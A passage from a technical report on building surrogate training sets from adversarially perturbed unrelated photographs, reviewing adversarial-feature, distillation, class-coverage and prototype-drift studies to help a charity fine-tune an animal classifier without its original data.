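An adversarially trained victim relies less on non-robust features, so PGD has fewer of them to add. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with such a victim, the new networks scored only 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. In the fixed case, 65.5% of the network's predictions matched the shifted labels, so it had mostly learned the shift, for example labelling cats as deer. At this budget the perturbations usually failed to change the victim's prediction, and the procedure kept these failures in the training set. The charity would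 discard them, so it might do better.

A larger budget should also help. In Crawford and colleagues' tests on an adversarially trained network, 24.5% of the successful attacks with a budget of 16/255 had little effect on other copies of the network. At 32/255, the share fell to 3.5%.

An attack on such a victim can also succeed without putting much of the target class into the picture. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that late in adversarial training, after the trainer lowers the learning rate, the network begins to memorise its perturbed training pictures. Attacks on new pictures then get easier, but the pictures that fool the network contain less and less of the class it assigns them. A surrogate set made from an overtrained victim of this kind could pass the charity's checks and still contain little information about the animals.

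### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network and contain almost nothing that another can learn. He trained ten more networks on the same task from different random weights. Then he changed the PGD step so that it lowered the victim's loss on the target class and, at the same time, the other ten networks' loss on the correct class:

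$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(i)} - \alpha\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{victim}}(x^{(i)}, t) + \tfrac{1}{10}\textstyle\sum_j \nabla_x L_j(x^{(i)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

If PGD gets the victim to classify a dog as an aeroplane partly by making the picture bluer, the ten other networks also respond to the blue, and their gradients cancel that part of the change. The remaining change is specific to the victim. With an $L_2$ budget, these perturbations fooled the victim 99.3% of the time and a freshly trained network 1.7% of the time. Ordinary PGD fooled the fresh network 82.5% of the time.

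He then trained new networks on both kinds of picture, with fixed targets. The table gives the percentage of real CIFAR-10 test pictures on which each network's answer matched the true label or the shifted one.

| Perturbation | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, $L_\infty$ budget | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Victim-specific, $L_\infty$ budget | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary PGD, $L_2$ budget | 33.2 | 27.3 |
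| Victim-specific, $L_2$ budget | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The new network learned from the victim-specific pictures to label cats as deer, as a person would expect from the pictures' labels. But even with ordinary PGD, the visible content sometimes influenced the network more than the faint patterns did, as the first row shows. Which has more influence depends on details of the attack and the training, which is another reason to avoid fixed targets.

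With fixed targets, accuracy was 7.8%, which could mean that the victim-specific perturbations were useless or only that they were weaker than the visible content. Crawford and colleagues also ran the test with random targets, where there is nothing to learn from the visible content. Accuracy was 11.3%, barely above chance, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD, so the victim-specific perturbations contained almost no information about the task.

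The charity plans to keep every picture that the victim assigns to its target class, but this check would let through nearly all of Nakkiran's pictures. A budget of about 8/255 avoids most pictures of this kind. The charity can't train ten more wildlife classifiers to look for the rest, because it has no wildlife photographs. Checking the labels again after augmentation should catch most of them, but only if the contractor trained the victim with similar augmentation.

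### Recovering a linear victim from unrelated pictures

The experiments so far perturbed pictures from the task itself. Arithmetic on a linear model suggests that unrelated pictures could work too. Take the linear victim from the previous section, with 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and a budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The charity collects 10,000 unrelated pictures and tosses a coin for each one to choose a label $s$, which is +1 for "badger" or −1 for "other". It then perturbs each picture towards its label:

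$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, s\, \operatorname{sign}(w).$$

Before the perturbation, the average "badger" picture and the average "other" picture differ only by chance, since the coin ignores what the pictures show. The perturbation moves the two groups in opposite directions, so their averages now differ by

$$\bar{x}'_{+} - \bar{x}'_{-} \approx 2\varepsilon\, \operatorname{sign}(w),$$

which is about 0.063 in size for every pixel value. If a pixel value varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.25, the chance difference between two averages of 5,000 pictures has a standard deviation of

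$$0.25 \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5000} + \tfrac{1}{5000}} = 0.005.$$

The signal is more than twelve times the noise, so the difference between the averages reveals the sign of practically every weight.

The simplest classifier one could train on these pictures uses that difference as its weights. Because the victim's weights all have the same size, the new weights point in nearly the same direction as the victim's. The cosine between them is 0.997, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The new classifier therefore ranks real animals from least to most badger-like almost as the victim does, although it was not trained on any.

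The new classifier may still put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the average unrelated picture has a margin of −0.5, like the teapot. The "badger" pictures end up around +0.46 and the "other" pictures around −1.46. The new classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, at −0.5 on the victim's scale, so it labels every real animal with a margin between −0.5 and 0 as "badger". Fine-tuning the victim starts from the right boundary, but these samples would push it in the same direction.

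Keeping only the signs of the weights also loses information if the weights differ in size, because 0.03 and 0.001 have the same sign. If the victim's weights follow a bell curve around zero, the cosine is at best about 0.80. An $L_2$ step would preserve the weights' relative sizes.

The number of pictures matters less than one might expect. With equal-sized weights, even 100 pictures would give a cosine of about 0.78. (The calculation treats pixel values as independent. In photographs they tend to rise and fall together, so a chance difference in overall brightness affects the whole picture at once, and the charity would need more pictures than this suggests.)

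It is unclear how much of this carries over to deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable to small perturbations mainly because they behave largely linearly. Ilyas and colleagues consider that explanation incomplete, partly because less linear classifiers haven't turned out to be more robust. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) finds that in a simple two-class problem with Gaussian data, a linear classifier can reach perfect accuracy even when nearly all its perturbed training data are mislabelled, but this property doesn't hold for CIFAR-10.

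### Pictures as background noise

In the linear model, the margin varies by about 0.14 between unrelated pictures, while the perturbation shifts it by 0.96, so the picture is little more than noise compared with the perturbation. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* reports something similar in deep networks for universal perturbations, which are single patterns that work on many pictures.

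The researchers added two inputs together and compared how strongly each input's logits correlated with the network's logits for the sum. They first tested this on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same class as one of the two photographs, and that photograph's logits had the stronger correlation 96% of the time. They then added a universal perturbation for "sea lion" to a photograph. The logits of the sum correlated with those of the perturbation and hardly at all with those of the photograph, although a person would see the photograph and barely notice the perturbation.

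If pictures are only background noise, it shouldn't matter much which ones an attacker uses to compute the perturbation. The researchers tested this on networks trained on ImageNet. They computed perturbations with an $L_\infty$ budget of 10/255 from ImageNet pictures and from three other datasets, then added them to ImageNet test pictures. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that reached the target class, averaged over eight targets, for three of the five networks.

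| Pictures used to compute the perturbation | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.0 | 71.6 | 66.3 |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 75.1 | 68.8 | 65.7 |
| VOC (everyday objects) | 74.7 | 68.8 | 65.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 73.4 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

COCO and VOC show many of the same things as ImageNet, such as dogs and cars, so Places365 is probably the fairest test. Places365 did slightly worse, but a perturbation computed from its pictures of places still moved most test pictures into classes such as "sea lion". This is good evidence that attacks on unrelated pictures find patterns that also matter to the network on pictures from its own task. White images and random noise did worse than photographs. The linear model doesn't predict this, because under that model a plain white square would be as good a background as any other, apart from the effects of clipping.

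The charity would use PGD to make a separate perturbation for each picture, and perturbations of this kind behaved differently from universal ones. When the network received such a perturbation without its picture, the logits were only weakly related to those for the perturbed picture. The researchers conclude that the perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with its picture. That doesn't prevent a network from learning from the combination, since Ilyas and colleagues also used a separate perturbation for each picture. But the evidence from universal perturbations applies only indirectly to the charity's perturbations.

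The charity could instead compute one universal perturbation per animal and add it to all the photos for that class. Every "badger" would contain the same pattern, and judging by the linear model, a network would learn it easily. But a deep network might memorise that pattern and learn little else about badgers. The researchers didn't train any new networks on their perturbed pictures.

### Labels without perturbation

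In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained new networks on unrelated pictures without perturbing them. He first trained a small network to 99.1% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. He then ran it on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and labelled each picture with the digit the network predicted, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when he adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match MNIST's.

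He got a similar result on CIFAR-10 without perturbing any pictures. He stopped training a network early, at 63.1% test accuracy, and ran it on the 50,000 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong, labelled with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on those scored 49.7% on real test pictures.

Wallace concludes that the 2019 experiment was a form of distillation. The wrong labels come from a trained model, so they show how that model responds to pictures, and a student model can learn from these responses even when they are wrong. On this view, the perturbation isn't necessary.

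Engstrom and colleagues largely accept the description but say it amounts to their own explanation. Their results hold when the new network has a different architecture from the victim, so it can't simply be recovering the victim's weights. It must be learning features from the victim. For example, if a half-trained victim associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse in a field "frog". A new network that learns from this mistake will also associate green with frogs, which often gives the right answer on real pictures.

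They also argue that agreement with the victim can't be enough by itself. Enough agreeing points can pin down a linear classifier, but a deep network is far more flexible. As evidence they cite an earlier failure to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. However, Frank and Davis did train a CIFAR-10 student to 69.2% on a teacher's outputs for noise, which weakens that evidence. Nakkiran's pictures are a better example, because the victim agreed with almost all of their labels and new networks still learned nothing useful from them. A surrogate set can teach a new network only if its pictures contain patterns that matter on real data.

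Wallace's results, like Frank and Davis's with photographs of food, make it less obvious that perturbing the images is worthwhile. But handwritten digits are an easy task, and Wallace's images of clothes must have received a reasonable spread of labels. The charity can't count on such a spread unless it perturbs its images.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rival explanation of the 2019 result that doesn't rely on useful features. It treats the training pictures as lying on a thin sheet in the space of all possible pictures. Training bends the decision boundary to pass a small distance $\varepsilon$ below every cat and $\varepsilon$ above every picture of guacamole, the other class in its example. An attack moves each cat down by $2\varepsilon$ and each guacamole up by $2\varepsilon$, across the boundary. A new network trained on the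 moved pictures with swapped labels also bends its boundary to pass $\varepsilon$ from each of them. The boundary therefore ends up almost where it was before, with real cats on the correct side.

The two explanations lead to different expectations for the charity. If the new network learns shared features, it can learn about badgers from perturbed teapots. But if it only reproduces the old boundary close to its training pictures, it may learn mainly where that boundary lies near teapots. Wallace's results with clothes and digits are easier to explain by shared features, but his pictures weren't perturbed.

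None of these works perturbs unrelated pictures with PGD, trains a new network on them and tests it on the original task. Ilyas and colleagues came closest, with 45.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from adjusted noise, but making those pictures required the features of real CIFAR-10 images. The missing experiment would need only a CIFAR-10 classifier, a collection of food photographs and the five steps of the 2019 experiment. Training another network on the unperturbed photographs, labelled with the classifier's predictions, would measure how much the perturbation adds.

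## Choosing labels and covering every class

Frank and Davis ran an experiment close to the missing one. They perturbed photographs of aircraft against a CIFAR-10 classifier, trained a new network to reproduce the classifier's outputs on them, and tested that network on real CIFAR-10 pictures. It scored 88.14%, while a network trained on the unperturbed photographs scored 11.39%, barely better than guessing. Photographs of food already worked well without perturbation, and perturbing them raised accuracy only from 93.24% to 93.55%. The labels are a good place to start in working out why the aircraft photographs did so badly and what the charity should do with its holiday photos.

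### What a label can record

Once the victim classifies a teapot as a badger, the charity can label the picture in several ways. A one-hot label gives badger a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The charity can also keep a frozen copy of the victim and use the probabilities it gives to all the classes, or soften those probabilities with a temperature $T$, as Li and Hoiem did. Suppose the victim has only three classes, and gives the teapot logits of 12 for badger, 4 for otter and 1 for fox.

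| Label | Badger | Otter | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full output | 0.9996 | 0.0003 | 0.00002 |
| Softened output, $T = 4$ | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The one-hot label preserves only the top class. The full output also preserves the order of the other classes, but their probabilities are so small that they barely affect the loss. If fine-tuning swapped the otter and fox logits, the loss on this picture wouldn't change with the one-hot label and would rise by about 0.001 with the full output. With the softened output, it would rise by about 0.045, provided training softens the new model's probabilities in the same way.

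Softening matters more for perturbed images than for ordinary ones because PGD pushes the target class's probability so close to 1 that, without softening, the full output is almost a one-hot label.

Frank and Davis compared label types on 50,000 unperturbed pictures of abstract computer-drawn patterns, which they call OpenGL images. The teacher was a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, and the student was a smaller ResNet-18. They repeated the comparison with CIFAR-10's own training pictures. The table shows the student's accuracy on real test pictures, in percent.

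| Label | CIFAR-10 pictures | OpenGL images |
|---|---|---|
| Softened output | 95.98 | 94.02 |
| One-hot | 96.09 | 91.68 |
| One-hot with label smoothing | 95.81 | 92.07 |

The label type made almost no difference on the real training pictures, but softened outputs added 2.3 points on the OpenGL images. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the winning class and divides it evenly among the others, so it softens a label without adding information about the teacher. It recovered only 0.4 of those points, which suggests that the useful information is which other classes the teacher favours. Frank and Davis think this information about nearby boundaries matters more when the pictures are unlike the teacher's training pictures, and they expect larger differences on harder tasks. They found that a temperature of 2 worked best with general photographs and 20 with synthetic images and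 specialised datasets. In the three-class example, a temperature of 20 would give 0.44, 0.30 and 0.26.

Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, trained without one-hot labels because forcing an unrelated picture into a single class seemed counterintuitive. That objection is weaker for perturbed pictures, and the networks of Ilyas and colleagues learned from one-hot targets alone. Still, the charity has the victim's weights and can get the softened outputs with one forward pass, so it has little reason to use one-hot labels instead.

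Someone who can only query the victim has less choice. If it returns just a class name, the label has to be one-hot. If it returns probabilities, they may not be the real ones: Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, propose a defence that alters the probabilities to hinder distillation but always keeps the top class the same. (A further option is to blend two labels. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, mix a picture's true label with the attack's target, but they did so in adversarial training, and a teapot has no true label among twenty animals.)

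### When the attack misses

Suppose the charity perturbs a beach photo towards "badger" and the victim gives it 0.60 for otter, 0.35 for badger and 0.05 for fox. If the label is the one-hot target, the gradient is 0.35 − 1 = −0.65 on the badger logit and +0.60 on the otter logit. Training would then raise the badger logit and lower the otter logit on a picture that the victim classifies as an otter, damaging the behaviour the sample is meant to protect.

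If the label is the victim's full output, every gradient is zero at the start of fine-tuning, because $p_k$ equals the label's value for every class. The labelled picture correctly records the victim's output even if the attack fails. If a picture meant to be classified as a badger is classified as an otter, the charity can keep it as long as it counts it as an otter, but it will have one fewer badger than planned.

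Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, discarded such pictures. They perturbed a task's own training pictures until each just crossed into its target class, and used the results as extra examples in distillation. They dropped a picture if a third class scored higher than both the original and the target, or if the procedure ran out of steps. Pictures that moved into a third class were not useful because they wanted samples on particular boundaries.

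Full outputs also help with augmentation, which can remove a faint perturbation from a picture and so make a one-hot label assigned beforehand wrong. If the frozen victim labels each picture after the flipping and recolouring, the label is right even if the badger pattern is gone.

### Measuring the spread over classes

To find out why some external datasets work and others don't, Frank and Davis ran each one through the teacher and counted how many pictures landed in each class. They summarise the counts in one number, the relative entropy. If $h_k$ is the share of pictures that the teacher assigns to class $k$, and there are $K$ classes, it is

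$$\frac{-\sum_k h_k \ln h_k}{\ln K}.$$

It is 1 when every class gets the same number and 0 when one class gets everything. (Elsewhere the term usually means a measure of difference between two distributions, which isn't quite what this is.)

If half of the pictures are in one of ten classes and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, the large class contributes $0.5 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.347$ to the entropy. The other nine, each with a share of 1/18, together contribute $0.5 \times \ln 18 \approx 1.445$. The total is 1.792, and dividing by $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$ gives 0.78. Since $10^{0.78}$ is about 6, this set is as spread out as one divided equally among six classes.

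The table lists this number next to the student's accuracy for two teachers, each with ten classes. The EuroSAT teacher classifies satellite images by land use.

| Pictures | CIFAR-10: relative entropy | CIFAR-10: accuracy | EuroSAT: relative entropy | EuroSAT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.999 | 95.98 | 0.994 | 98.60 |
| OpenGL images | 0.939 | 94.02 | 0.954 | 98.45 |
| Simple coloured shapes | 0.801 | 92.08 | 0.653 | 98.05 |
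| Food | 0.711 | 93.24 | 0.776 | 97.55 |
| Aircraft | 0.116 | 11.39 | 0.664 | 59.00 |

The aircraft photographs cover the equivalent of only 1.3 of CIFAR-10's ten classes, which explains why the student performed so badly. Frank and Davis compare distillation to sampling a signal. With too few samples in a region, nobody can reconstruct what the teacher does there. In their example with a small classifier of handwritten digits, OpenGL images covered every class and produced a student with 92.89% accuracy, while CIFAR-10 images covered only some classes and produced one with 38.78%.

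Above that level, relative entropy is only a rough guide. Food did better than coloured shapes for the CIFAR-10 teacher despite having lower relative entropy. For the EuroSAT teacher, shapes and aircraft had nearly the same relative entropy, but their results differed by 39 points.

The number can also be close to 1 when a class is missing entirely. If nine of ten classes have equal shares and the tenth has none, it is $\ln 9 / \ln 10 \approx 0.95$. If one of the charity's twenty animals were missing and the other nineteen had equal shares, it would be 0.98, so the charity should look at the twenty counts themselves.

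### How much balance is worth

Nayak and colleagues tested coverage more directly. They fixed the number of pictures at about 10,000 and varied how many of CIFAR-10's classes the teacher assigned to them. With a mixture of house numbers and Tiny ImageNet photographs, the student's accuracy rose from 23.36% with two classes to 32.08% with six and 44.42% with all ten. With CIFAR-10's own pictures, it rose from 19.56% to 71.24%. Since the number of pictures was fixed, the gain came from covering more classes.

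Uneven coverage does much less harm than missing classes. Frank and Davis made two sets of 20,000 OpenGL images, one balanced and one long-tailed, meaning that a few classes had many pictures and most had few. Students trained on the balanced set scored 90.34%, compared with 88.93% for the long-tailed set. With mixup, which blends pairs of pictures, the scores were 92.32% and 91.39%. The charity can therefore accept having 300 badgers and 500 otters, but it should worry about a class with only three examples.

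The largest gains that Nayak and colleagues report for balancing are hard to attribute to balancing alone. A CIFAR-10 student trained only on photographs of house numbers reached 40.46% accuracy. The teacher had put more than half of these photographs into one class and only 23 of 50,000 into another. Filling the scarce classes with Tiny ImageNet photographs raised accuracy to 64.90%, but filling them with random noise raised it only to 46.77%. Tiny ImageNet alone, without balancing, gave 66.94%, so most of the 24-point gain seems to have come from adding better pictures.

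Their published class counts allow a similar check across datasets. After balancing, random noise, computer-rendered scenes, and the mixture of house numbers and Tiny ImageNet all had a relative entropy of 0.99 or more. Students trained on these sets scored 31.30%, 47.18% and 64.90% respectively. Because the sets were almost equally balanced, the gap of more than 30 points between the lowest and highest scores is attributable to the content of the pictures.

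Fang, Bao and colleagues (2021) found in *Mosaicking to Distill* that balancing each external dataset, by sampling more often from its scarce classes, made students worse. With teachers for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, the students' average accuracy fell from 38.15% to 28.08% when the external data were photographs of places, and from 26.63% to 22.58% when they were house numbers. With a teacher that identifies bird species, it fell from 11.07% to 4.56%. They suspect that the few pictures in a scarce class are mostly misclassified outliers, and that a student trained repeatedly on the same outliers overfits to them.

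The two results don't really conflict, because Nayak and colleagues added new pictures while Fang and colleagues repeated old ones. This is a good argument for perturbation, because PGD can fill the "badger" class with 500 different photographs, whereas re-sampling might repeat the same four 125 times each.

### Equal shares or the nearest class

Targeted perturbation lets the charity choose a target label for each picture. The simplest rule is to target the animal that the victim ranks second, since that boundary is usually the easiest to reach. But if the victim ranks seal or otter second for most beach pictures, the surrogate set will consist mostly of those two classes. Equal quotas with random assignment avoid this, but they require more steps and more of the attacks fail.

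Heo and colleagues compared something like these two rules. They drew each picture's target at random with probability

$$\frac{q_k}{1 - q_c},$$

where $q_k$ is the teacher's probability for the candidate class and $q_c$ its probability for the picture's own class. If the teacher gives a picture 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for deer, the attack aims at "dog" 70% of the time. They wanted to concentrate on classes that the teacher finds hard to tell apart. Students trained with these targets reached 87.32% on CIFAR-10, and students trained with uniformly random targets reached 87.08%. Ordinary distillation without any perturbed pictures gave 86.66%.

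So random targets gave most of the benefit. These students also trained on all of CIFAR-10 with correct labels, so they had examples of every class even if the choice of targets was uneven. The charity doesn't have that protection, and a gain of a quarter of a point isn't worth the risk of leaving a class without examples.

One could combine the rules by giving each class an equal quota and filling it with the pictures already nearest to that class. This would save some steps, but unlike random assignment, it would tie the labels to what the pictures visibly show.

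Equal quotas probably don't match the contractor's pictures, because a camera in a wood takes far more photographs of deer than of badgers. Nayak and colleagues trained teachers on two-class problems in which one class combined seven digits or types of clothing and the other combined three. Balanced sets still produced better students in most of their tests. With 4,000 pictures on the digits, for example, students scored 91.38% with a balanced set and 84.66% with an unbalanced one. However, their test pictures were split equally between the two classes, which favours students trained on balanced sets. If nine in ten of the charity's future photographs will show deer, the charity might reasonably give deer a larger share of the set.

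### Pairs on either side of a boundary

The attack that made the aircraft photographs usable differs from the deep perturbation described so far. Frank and Davis designed it to cover classes and mark the boundaries between them.

1. Pick a target class that the teacher doesn't currently assign to the picture.
2. Perturb the picture towards that class, adapting the step size along the way.
3. Keep two versions, one from just before the teacher's answer changes and one from just after. Both have to lie within a set range of probability, so that they are close to the boundary.
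4. Copy both, and push each copy one step deeper into the class it is already in.

One photograph of an aircraft can become four training pictures, for example two that the teacher classifies as "airplane" and two that it classifies as "frog". The pair closest to the boundary helps locate it, and the deeper copies sample the regions on either side. The close pair only works with soft labels. If the teacher gives the second picture in that pair a probability of 0.55 for "frog", a one-hot label would train the student to classify it as a frog with certainty, pushing the student's boundary away from the teacher's.

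The table shows how the attack affected the student's accuracy, in percent, for the worst real dataset in each case and for photographs of food.

| Teacher's task | Worst pictures | Unperturbed | Perturbed | Food, unperturbed | Food, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Aircraft | 11.39 | 88.14 | 93.24 | 93.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | Aircraft | 23.01 | 58.90 | 71.45 | 72.64 |
| EuroSAT | Aircraft | 59.00 | 96.95 | 97.55 | 98.45 |
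| Types of aircraft | Satellite images | 7.17 | 10.74 | 70.54 | 73.60 |

Coverage probably accounts for most of the 77-point improvement in the first row, where nine classes went from almost no pictures to plenty. Frank and Davis didn't test the parts of the attack separately, but gains were much smaller where coverage was already better. The whole attack added only 0.3 points with food photographs, which already reached a fair number of classes, and the boundary samples of Heo and colleagues gained 0.7 points when added to a complete training set.

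The table also shows what coverage can't do. In every row, the perturbed bad pictures did worse than unperturbed food. Frank and Davis put this down to the limited variety of aircraft and satellite images. An aircraft pushed into ten classes still shows an aircraft against the sky, so the student learns how the teacher responds to frog patterns on that one kind of background. (The aircraft dataset is also a good deal smaller than the 50,000 photographs of food, so some of the gap may be a matter of numbers.)

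The last row is discouraging. Aircraft types differ in small details, and satellite images of fields apparently contain too little to build those details from, even after perturbation. The charity's twenty animals are easier to tell apart, but if the contractor's list had included six species of bat, this result would be a reason to test those classes separately.

### Which pictures to collect

PGD can make the external data cover every class but can't add variety, so the charity should choose a dataset that is already varied. For an easy task, the choice may hardly matter. *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports that a student distilled from a handwritten-digit classifier reached 96.0% accuracy with photographs of house numbers and 95.7% with pictures of clothing. With a CIFAR-10 teacher, however, a dataset of similar photographs gave 91.2% and street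 scenes gave 44.5%. With a CIFAR-100 teacher, the results were 69.0% and 13.3%. None of these images were perturbed, so PGD may be able to close part of the gap.

Similarity to the original data helps, but it isn't essential. Nayak and colleagues combined house numbers with photographs of celebrities, which are unrelated to CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, and the student reached 75.87% accuracy. Adding fruit and vegetables raised this to 76.33%. Using Tiny ImageNet instead, which shares some classes with CIFAR-10, gave 79.19%, compared with 83.03% for the teacher.

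Image detail seems to matter too. For the teacher that identifies types of aircraft, Frank and Davis got 83.91% with ImageNet photographs of other things and 69.21% with OpenGL images. CIFAR-10 images gave only 11.40%, although they are varied and some show aeroplanes. This is probably because they are only 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them doesn't add the detail the teacher relies on. The charity should start from photographs at least as sharp as the victim's input.

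Augmentation is an easy way to add more variety. A student trained on OpenGL images without augmentation reached 31.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and strong augmentation and mixup raised this to the 94.02% reported above. The gain was much smaller for CIFAR-10's own images, from 87.33% to 95.98%. The distortions don't need to preserve an abstract pattern's label, because the pattern has no true label and the teacher supplies a new one after each distortion.

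All this becomes harder with stronger teachers. When Frank and Davis replaced the ResNet-50 with a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the accuracy of CIFAR-10 students trained on food photographs fell from 93.24% to 56.43% and 72.60%, respectively. Students trained on OpenGL images did better, at 87.03% and 83.30%. Tripling the training time for the transformer's student added more than 7 points on the OpenGL images, so Frank and Davis think that strong teachers slow distillation but don't rule out any dataset. That seems plausible for CIFAR-10, but when the teachers classified cat and dog breeds, students trained on food photographs reached only 38.13% and 14.72%, and closing a gap that large would take a lot of extra training.

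### Copying a victim and editing it

Every student in these experiments started from random weights, so it could hardly learn a class that had no surrogate pictures. The charity's victim already knows the twenty animals, so a class without surrogate pictures is only unprotected against whatever harm the sheepdog pictures do.

The choice of label may matter more here than in distillation. Suppose the surrogate set contains no images perturbed into otters. With one-hot labels, every image in the set lowers the otter logit a little, as the sheepdog images do. With softened outputs as labels, a teapot perturbed into a badger might have a label of 0.11 for otter. If fine-tuning pushes the model's softened probability for otter below 0.11 on that image, the gradient $p_k - y_k$ turns negative and training raises the otter logit again. The badger examples would then help the model keep recognizing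 otters, but only to the extent that the effect on perturbed teapots carries over to photographs of otters.

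## Whether the stand-ins hold once the model's weights change

PGD computes each perturbation for the victim's original weights, but fine-tuning changes those weights from its first step. A teapot image perturbed to have badger features may lose them as the weights change. It may also keep them while images of real badgers lose theirs, in which case the surrogate set no longer protects the badger class.

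### How a stand-in and its class come apart

Both failures can happen in the linear victim, where every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and the perturbation raises the teapot's margin by 0.96, from −0.5 to +0.46. If fine-tuning reverses the sign of a share $q$ of the weights, the same perturbation raises the margin by only

$$0.96\,(1 - 2q).$$

With the signs of a tenth of the weights reversed, the perturbation adds 0.77 to the margin. If the unperturbed teapot's margin is still −0.5, the perturbed teapot's is +0.27, so the model still classifies it as a badger. That holds until nearly a quarter of the weights have changed sign, because the perturbation uses every pixel value and its effect doesn't depend much on any small group of weights.

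A real badger may depend on far fewer weights. Suppose its margin is +0.4, with +0.6 coming from facial stripes that cover a tenth of the pixel values and −0.2 from everything else. If the reversed weights are the ones for the stripes, the margin falls to −0.8. The victim then misclassifies real badgers, but the teapot's badger probability falls only from 0.61 to 0.57, so the surrogate set would do little to prevent the change.

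The opposite failure, where the teapot drops out of the class but real badgers stay in, does less harm. Training then pushes the model to restore a response that the charity doesn't need, which wastes effort and may interfere with training on the sheepdogs.

After fine-tuning, the charity can't detect the dangerous failure by testing the model on the surrogate set, because it has just trained the model on those pictures. It could hold back a tenth of the set and test on that. Good results would show that the protection extends to other perturbed holiday photos, but not that it extends to badgers.

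### Measuring it on real photographs

Measuring how often the original and fine-tuned victim models agree can reveal changes that don't change overall accuracy. If each model labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, their errors may fall on the same 100 photographs or on entirely different ones, so the models could agree on as few as 80% of the photographs.

Measuring agreement also needs no labels. The charity can run new photographs from its cameras through both models and count how often their answers match, excluding sheepdogs, on which it wants the models to differ. With 400 photographs, a measured agreement of 95% is accurate to within about two percentage points. But 400 photographs is only about twenty per species, so the models could often disagree on a rare species without lowering overall agreement much.

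Features can show a problem before any answer changes. Let $P$ be the average feature vector of real badgers and $m$ the average for their stand-ins, each measured with the old and the new weights. Then

$$m_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{new}} = (m_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{old}}) + (\Delta_{\text{stand-in}} - \Delta_{\text{real}}),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the distance and direction that the average has moved. The stand-ins stay as close to real badgers as they were if both averages move together. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, call the movement of the real average prototype drift and use its length to measure how out of date a stored prototype has become.

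The cosine between the estimated and real movements of the average measures how closely their directions agree. If both movements have the same length, a cosine of 0.9 leaves an error of about 45% of that length, and a cosine of 0.7 leaves an error of about 77%. Below 0.5, the error exceeds 100%, and it would be more accurate to assume that the average hadn't moved.

### Tracking old classes with perturbed pictures

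Goswami and colleagues directly measured whether the stand-ins hold in continual learning. Their network learns its classes in batches and keeps only a prototype for each old class, which is the average of the features it computed from that class's pictures. It assigns a new picture to the class with the nearest prototype. Learning another batch changes the network's weights, and the stored prototypes go out of date. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) explains that predictions then lean towards the newest classes, and that the old prototypes can't be recomputed without the old pictures.

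An earlier method, SDC, estimates the drift from the new batch's own pictures. It measures how far the features of each picture moved during training and gives more weight to pictures near the old prototype. This works badly when few new pictures lie near it, because different regions of feature space move in different ways. Goswami and colleagues therefore make pictures that do lie near it. Their method, adversarial drift compensation, applies the feature-space attack described earlier to the 100 new pictures closest to the prototype of each old class $k$, using the old network and three gradient steps. Let $A_k$ be the set of pictures that reach the class. After training on the new batch, the researchers run these pictures through both networks and move the prototype by their average change:

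$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{x' \in A_k}\big(f_{\text{new}}(x') - f_{\text{old}}(x')\big), \qquad \hat{P}_k^{\text{new}} = P_k^{\text{old}} + \hat{\Delta}_k.$$

For example, a network with two features might have an old prototype at (4.0, 1.0). If the perturbed pictures average (3.8, 1.1) in the old network and (4.4, 2.0) in the new one, their average has moved by (0.6, 0.9). The formula moves the prototype by the same amount, to (4.6, 1.9). Because it uses only this movement, the pictures' average doesn't have to match the old prototype exactly.

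During each update, distillation on the new batch's ordinary pictures keeps the model's old outputs roughly steady. The researchers think the perturbations keep working because the old and new networks stay similar in this way.

To test the estimates on CIFAR-100, split into five batches, the researchers used the real old data to compute the true drift of every old class. The cosine similarity between estimated and true drift started at around 0.9 and fell to an average of 0.7 at its lowest as the network kept changing. For SDC, on the same trained networks, it was around 0.15, and for some classes it was negative. This is the best evidence that perturbed images move with the class they represent, and that the perturbation causes this.

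The table gives percent accuracy over all classes after the last batch. Every column uses the same training recipe and kind of classifier, but different prototypes.

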